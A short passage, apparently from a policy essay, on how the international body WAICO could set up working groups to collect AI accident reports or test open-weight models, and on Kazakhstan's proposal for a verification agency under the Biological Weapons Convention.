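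WAICO could still become more useful, because its council can set up new bodies and working groups. One of these could collect reports of AI accidents or test open-weight models, which would not require access to Chinese companies. Inspecting unpublished models would require Beijing's consent. Kazakhstan, a founding member where the Soviet Union had built a factory for anthrax weapons, has supported that kind of oversight for biological weapons. It proposed an international agency with its own technical staff to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (Kazakhstan, 2024).
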